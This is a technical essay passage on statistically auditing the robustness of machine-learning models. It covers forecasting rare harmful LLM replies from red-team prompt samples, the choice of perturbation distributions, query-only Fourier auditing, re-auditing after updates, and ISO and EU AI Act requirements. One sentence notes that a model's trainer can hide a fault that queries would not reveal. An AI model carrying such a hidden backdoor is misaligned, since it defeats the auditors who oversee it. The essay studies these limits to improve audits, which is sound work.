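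The line can give a forecast that is far too low if the test misses a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts is written in an unusual style that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the forecast in the example would still be a highest risk of 0.04% among 100,000 prompts, even though about ten of those prompts would each have a risk of 50%. This is the same problem as missing a failure region in importance sampling, and a good fit to the ten observed points does not rule it out.

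Forecasts can also be too high. The fitted line always rises towards an elicitation probability of 1, but a model might have a safeguard that keeps this probability below 1% for every prompt. In the example, the forecast would pass 1% at about 7 million prompts. In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast.

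Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling adds another upward error. If 10,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 1% and the tester draws 100 replies to each, the highest observed rate will usually be 6% or 7%. Fitting the tail to these rates would overstate the risk from rarer prompts, because the differences between the rates are due to chance. Since many different replies can contain the same harmful information, Jones and colleagues tried estimating elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 replies per prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

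The fit also describes the prompts as much as the model. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* argues that in work where each sample is a different prompt from a database, the scaling law may reflect how harmful the prompts are instead of how the model's replies vary in a given situation. A new set of prompts could therefore produce a different slope even for the same model.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They tested forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude.

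## Where audits of models in use break down

An audit draws a conclusion about a model in use from a limited sample. That conclusion can be false even if the draws are independent and the arithmetic is right. The perturbation distribution may be wrong, the draws may cover too few inputs, the auditor may only be able to query the model, or the owner may have changed the model since the audit.

### A wrong perturbation distribution

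An auditor who models the noise as Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 55 for 10 features and 528 for 32. If the auditor knew the direction towards a flat failure boundary, only the noise in that direction would matter, and 128 recordings of real noise would be enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 6%. With an unfamiliar model, the auditor doesn't know this direction, so any of the entries might matter.

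Errors in the assumed correlations between features can add up even when each is too small to notice. Suppose a model fails when noise raises the average of its features past a threshold. An auditor who assumes the noise is independent across features puts that threshold at 3 standard deviations and calculates a failure probability of p = 0.13%. If the noise in every pair of features has a correlation of 0.05, the true p is 3% with 32 features and 40% with 3,072. A hundred recordings would not reveal the error in any single pair, because they estimate each correlation with a standard error of about 0.1.

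The covariance matrix also does not determine how often extreme values occur. Laplace noise exceeds 5 standard deviations about 1,500 times as often as Gaussian noise with the same variance. The difference matters most when a single feature causes the failure. If 3,072 independent features contribute equally, their sum is so close to Gaussian that the Laplace and Gaussian values of p differ by about 2%.

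Some perturbed inputs cannot occur. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, added random perturbations to 1,000 MNIST digits and found that essentially every result contained an impossible pixel value. This happens because each image has so many features. Most pixels in a digit are black, and noise pushes each of them below black half the time. With 600 black pixels, the chance that none goes below black is about 10^−181.

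They compared two remedies, both of which first flip the noise on black pixels so that it can only brighten them. Rejecting every image that still had an impossible value discarded 98.5% of the draws. Clipping each impossible value to the nearest possible one discarded none and, for one network, found more than twice as many failures in the same two hours. But clipping shortens many perturbations and piles up values at the limits, so it changes the distribution of perturbations. The new distribution may be more realistic, since a real camera also saturates.

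### Searching for unfavourable noise

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the auditor knows the distribution of perturbations. It defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in an admissible set, with all perturbations kept within a fixed limit. The result depends heavily on which distributions the set includes. The measure is ordinary probabilistic robustness if the set has only one distribution, but it becomes worst-case robustness if the set has every distribution within the limit, because the worst one puts all its probability on a single adversarial example.

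Their own set lies in between, and they search it in three steps:

1. Describe the noise by a mixture of 3 to 12 Gaussians over a small, coarse pattern. Enlarge each pattern to the size of the image, and limit the change to any value.
2. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust the mixture by gradient descent, so that the noise reduces the correct class's lead over its best rival on the training images.
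3. Draw noise from the fitted mixture for each test image and count how often the classifier is still right.

The coarse pattern avoids the millions of covariance entries that full-size noise would need. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Each figure is the share of perturbations that did not cause a correctly classified image to be misclassified. For PGD, it is the share of correctly classified images that withstood a short attack.

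| Network | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Fitted noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.3% | 97.2% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| ResNet50 | 92.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% | 5.8% |
| VGG16 | 89.1% | 93.4% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| WideResNet50 | 94.2% | 96.3% | 81.3% | 6.9% |

For ResNet18, the fitted noise caused about five times as many errors as Gaussian noise. ResNet18 was the most robust of the four networks under Gaussian noise but only third under fitted noise, where ResNet50 came first. An auditor who chose between these networks by testing with Gaussian noise could pick the wrong one.

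Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound. They got 76.3% with noise that could depend on both the image and its label, and 64.9% for the same network when the noise could depend only on the label. The first kind of noise includes the second as a special case, so its true minimum is at most 64.9%, and the search that gave 76.3% did not find it. Each fitted mixture shows only that some noise within the limit is at least that harmful.

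The estimate could also be far too pessimistic. The method learns from the images and the classifier's weaknesses, without any recordings of real noise, so the noise it finds may never occur in use. The method works best as a sensitivity check. If p barely changes under the fitted noise, the choice of distribution probably matters little, while a large change is a reason to measure the real noise. The check also requires gradients, which an outside auditor often does not have.

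### Dividing the draws among inputs

Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 inputs at random from those a model receives, draws 10,000 perturbations of each, and sees no failures in the 10 million runs. How strongly this result supports the auditor's claim about the model depends on what that claim is.

For one input chosen in advance, the 3/N rule puts p below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The same limit holds for all 1,000 inputs at once, because if any of them had a higher p, the chance of the audit finding no failures would be below 5%. Their average p is below 3 in 10 million, also with 95% confidence.

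If some inputs fail and the auditor wants to vouch for the rest, some of the rest may have passed by luck. If all 1,000 inputs had a failure probability of 0.03%, about 50 of them would show no failures. To be 95% confident about every clean input, the auditor has to divide the 5% error allowance among the 1,000 inputs, which raises the upper limit on each one's failure probability to about 0.1%.

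Even if an audit of 1,000 random inputs finds no failures, up to 0.3% of all inputs in the population could be fragile. The audit may have missed all of them, and each could fail on every draw. The average p over the population could therefore be as high as 0.3%, about 10,000 times the limit for the tested inputs. Testing more inputs would lower this figure, but taking more draws per input would not.

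| How the auditor divides 10 million clean draws | Limit on p for every tested input | Limit on the share of all inputs with p above 0.1% | Limit on average p over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 10 million draws | 0.00003% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 inputs, 10,000 draws each | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 inputs, 100 draws each | 3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 10 million inputs, 1 draw each | 95% | 0.03% | 0.00003% |

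All these limits hold with 95% confidence, but those in the last two columns require inputs drawn at random from the model's actual use. A thousand images from a public benchmark can support the limits in the second column but not those in the last two.

Downing and Bultan spread their draws over 1,000 or 2,000 inputs to find as many and as varied failures as possible. They count the failures found in a fixed time and the distinct confusions among them, such as a cat classified as a dog. In two hours with 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they found 1,310 failures of ResNet50, covering 132 confusions. An engineer can learn a lot from these examples, but the count is hard to interpret as an audit result without the number of draws, because a faster computer would find more failures in the same model.

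A changed label is not always an error. If the regions around a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog overlap, an input in both regions could reasonably get either label. In one set of tests on two networks, 2% to 4% of the apparent failures were of this kind. Such cases hardly matter when failures are common, but they could account for most of the failures when failures are very rare.

### Auditing with queries alone

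An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the predicted labels can still use plain Monte Carlo, but not splitting, which needs a score. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2025) proposes a method for this situation that estimates both robustness and fairness from one set of queries.

The method is easiest to follow for a model with yes-or-no features and two possible labels, all coded as +1 or −1. If the features are independent and each value is equally likely, one can write any such model as a weighted sum of products of features, with one product for every subset S of the features. The weights c_S are the Fourier coefficients, and their squares add up to 1. If noise flips each feature with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the chance that the label changes is

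p = ½ (1 − Σ ρ^|S| c_S²),

where |S| is the number of features in the subset. (The paper gives the sum itself as the probability of a change, but the sum equals 1 − 2p.) With a 1% chance of flipping each feature, a model that copies one feature has p = 1%. A model that multiplies 32 features together has p = 24%, because any single flip reverses its answer.

With 32 features there are about 4.3 billion coefficients, so the auditor looks only for large ones, using the Goldreich-Levin algorithm:

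1. Put all the subsets in one bucket, whose squared coefficients add up to 1.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether a subset contains the next feature.
3. Estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each new bucket from queries, and discard buckets below a threshold.
4. Repeat until every remaining bucket holds a single subset, and put the coefficients found into the formula.

At a threshold of 0.01, at most 100 buckets can remain after each round, because the sums over all buckets add up to 1. The number of rounds equals the number of features, so the search avoids exponential growth. But estimating the sums to within a standard error of 0.0025 takes up to 160,000 pairs of inputs per round, or about 10 million model runs for 32 features. Plain Monte Carlo estimates p to within one percentage point with 2,500 pairs.

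Ajarra and colleagues state that the number of queries grows like 1/ε for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for plain sampling. This rate seems too good to hold in general. If noise flips each feature with probability one half, the perturbed input is unrelated to the original, so p depends only on how common each label is, and measuring that takes about 1/ε² queries.

The method can also fail when many features each matter a little. For example, if a model returns the majority vote of about 3,000 features, each squared single-feature coefficient is about 0.0002, so a threshold of 0.01 discards them all. The formula then gives p = 50%, but the true value with 1% flips is about 6%.

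Ajarra and colleagues tested robustness estimates on a simple model for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with 1,000 samples. At three noise levels, the average error was 0.016, 0.078 and 0.139 for their Fourier method and 0.033, 0.333 and 0.299 for uniform sampling. The last two errors for uniform sampling are too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of a proportion from 1,000 draws is at most 0.016. Uniform sampling probably estimated a different quantity from the reference value, so these results are weak evidence that the Fourier method is more accurate.

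Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can also hide a fault in it that no practical number of queries would reveal.

### After an update

An audit applies to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask when an audit's result can still hold after the model changes. Their fairness measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable prediction. They mention worst-case robustness as a possible extension but do not test it.

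In this setting, the owner tells the auditor in advance what kinds of model might replace the current one. The auditor then uses labelled examples from the current model to find replacements with the same statistical parity. A weak audit has to find one such replacement, while a strong audit has to find all of them. Under the formula for weak audits, 1,000 candidate models require about 86,000 examples for an error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with about 37,000 for a single candidate. Checking many possible updates together therefore needs far fewer examples than auditing each one separately.

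For infinite families of models, the number of examples needed depends on the SP dimension, a measure of how many different ways models in the family can treat the two groups. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, and if the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

The experiments replaced a logistic regression model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 examples, the estimates of statistical parity were off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on a dataset of student grades.

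Errors of that size may be acceptable for fairness, but robustness audits often concern much smaller rates. If two versions of a model give different answers on a fraction c of perturbed inputs, their average rates of wrong answers can differ by up to c. An update that changes one answer in 1,000 could raise the rate from one in a million to about one in 1,000, and a comparison on 1,000 perturbed inputs would miss the change 37% of the time. Ruling out a difference above one in a million takes about 3 million perturbed inputs on which both versions agree, so the auditor might as well repeat the audit.

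### What standards and law require

The main international standards on this subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began the series with an overview of methods (ISO, 2021) and added a standard on formal verification (ISO, 2023). It then circulated a draft of the third part, on statistical methods (ISO, 2025). Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue still lists the standard as under development.

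The draft requires organisations to document the conditions in which the model will operate, and to choose and justify a pass threshold before the test. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations and, after release, regularly repeat the assessment on data that represent actual use. The draft only recommends describing the perturbations' type, variability and intensity, but it requires organisations to document any algorithm that generated or altered the test data, and this documentation may indirectly reveal the distribution.

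The draft does not require any particular sample size or confidence level, and it counts a model as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. Read literally, it would let ten draws without a failure satisfy a threshold of 0.1%, although they only show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 26%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test 90% of the time. ISO also writes that statistical approaches "can explore the entire input space", which is not realistic for a model with thousands of features.

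The EU's AI Act is even more general. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it does not specify a perturbation distribution, a sample size or a confidence level. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

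European standards are meant to fill in the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law, and StandICT's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists robustness among the subjects that the planned AI trustworthiness standards should cover. The work is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for a separate part on robustness, EN 18229-5, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project. (DIN is Germany's standards body.)

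Auditors can already report more than these rules demand. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add independent Gaussian noise to each numeric feature in proportion to that feature's spread, and leave categories such as gender unchanged. They then estimate an error level that the model stays below in 95% of noise draws. A reader can tell exactly what noise the estimate covers. But the 95% is a share of noise draws, not the auditor's confidence in the estimate, which depends on the number of draws.

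### What an audit report has to disclose

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a failure probability or a claim of robustness:

- the perturbation distribution, including its scale, any correlations, the treatment of impossible values, and the evidence that it resembles real noise
- what counted as a failure
- how the auditor chose the inputs, how many there were, and the number of draws and failures for each
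- whether the result applies to single inputs, to all the tested inputs or to a wider population, and with what confidence
- the sampling method and, if it was not plain Monte Carlo, the proposal or score function and any checks for missed failure regions
- the exact version of the model, including its numerical precision, and the date of the test.

The report on the clean audit of 1,000 inputs could state that the auditor drew the inputs at random from one month's use of a named version of the model, perturbed each 10,000 times with independent Gaussian noise of a stated size, clipped to the possible range, and found no label changes. It could then conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of that month's inputs have a failure probability above 0.1% under this noise.
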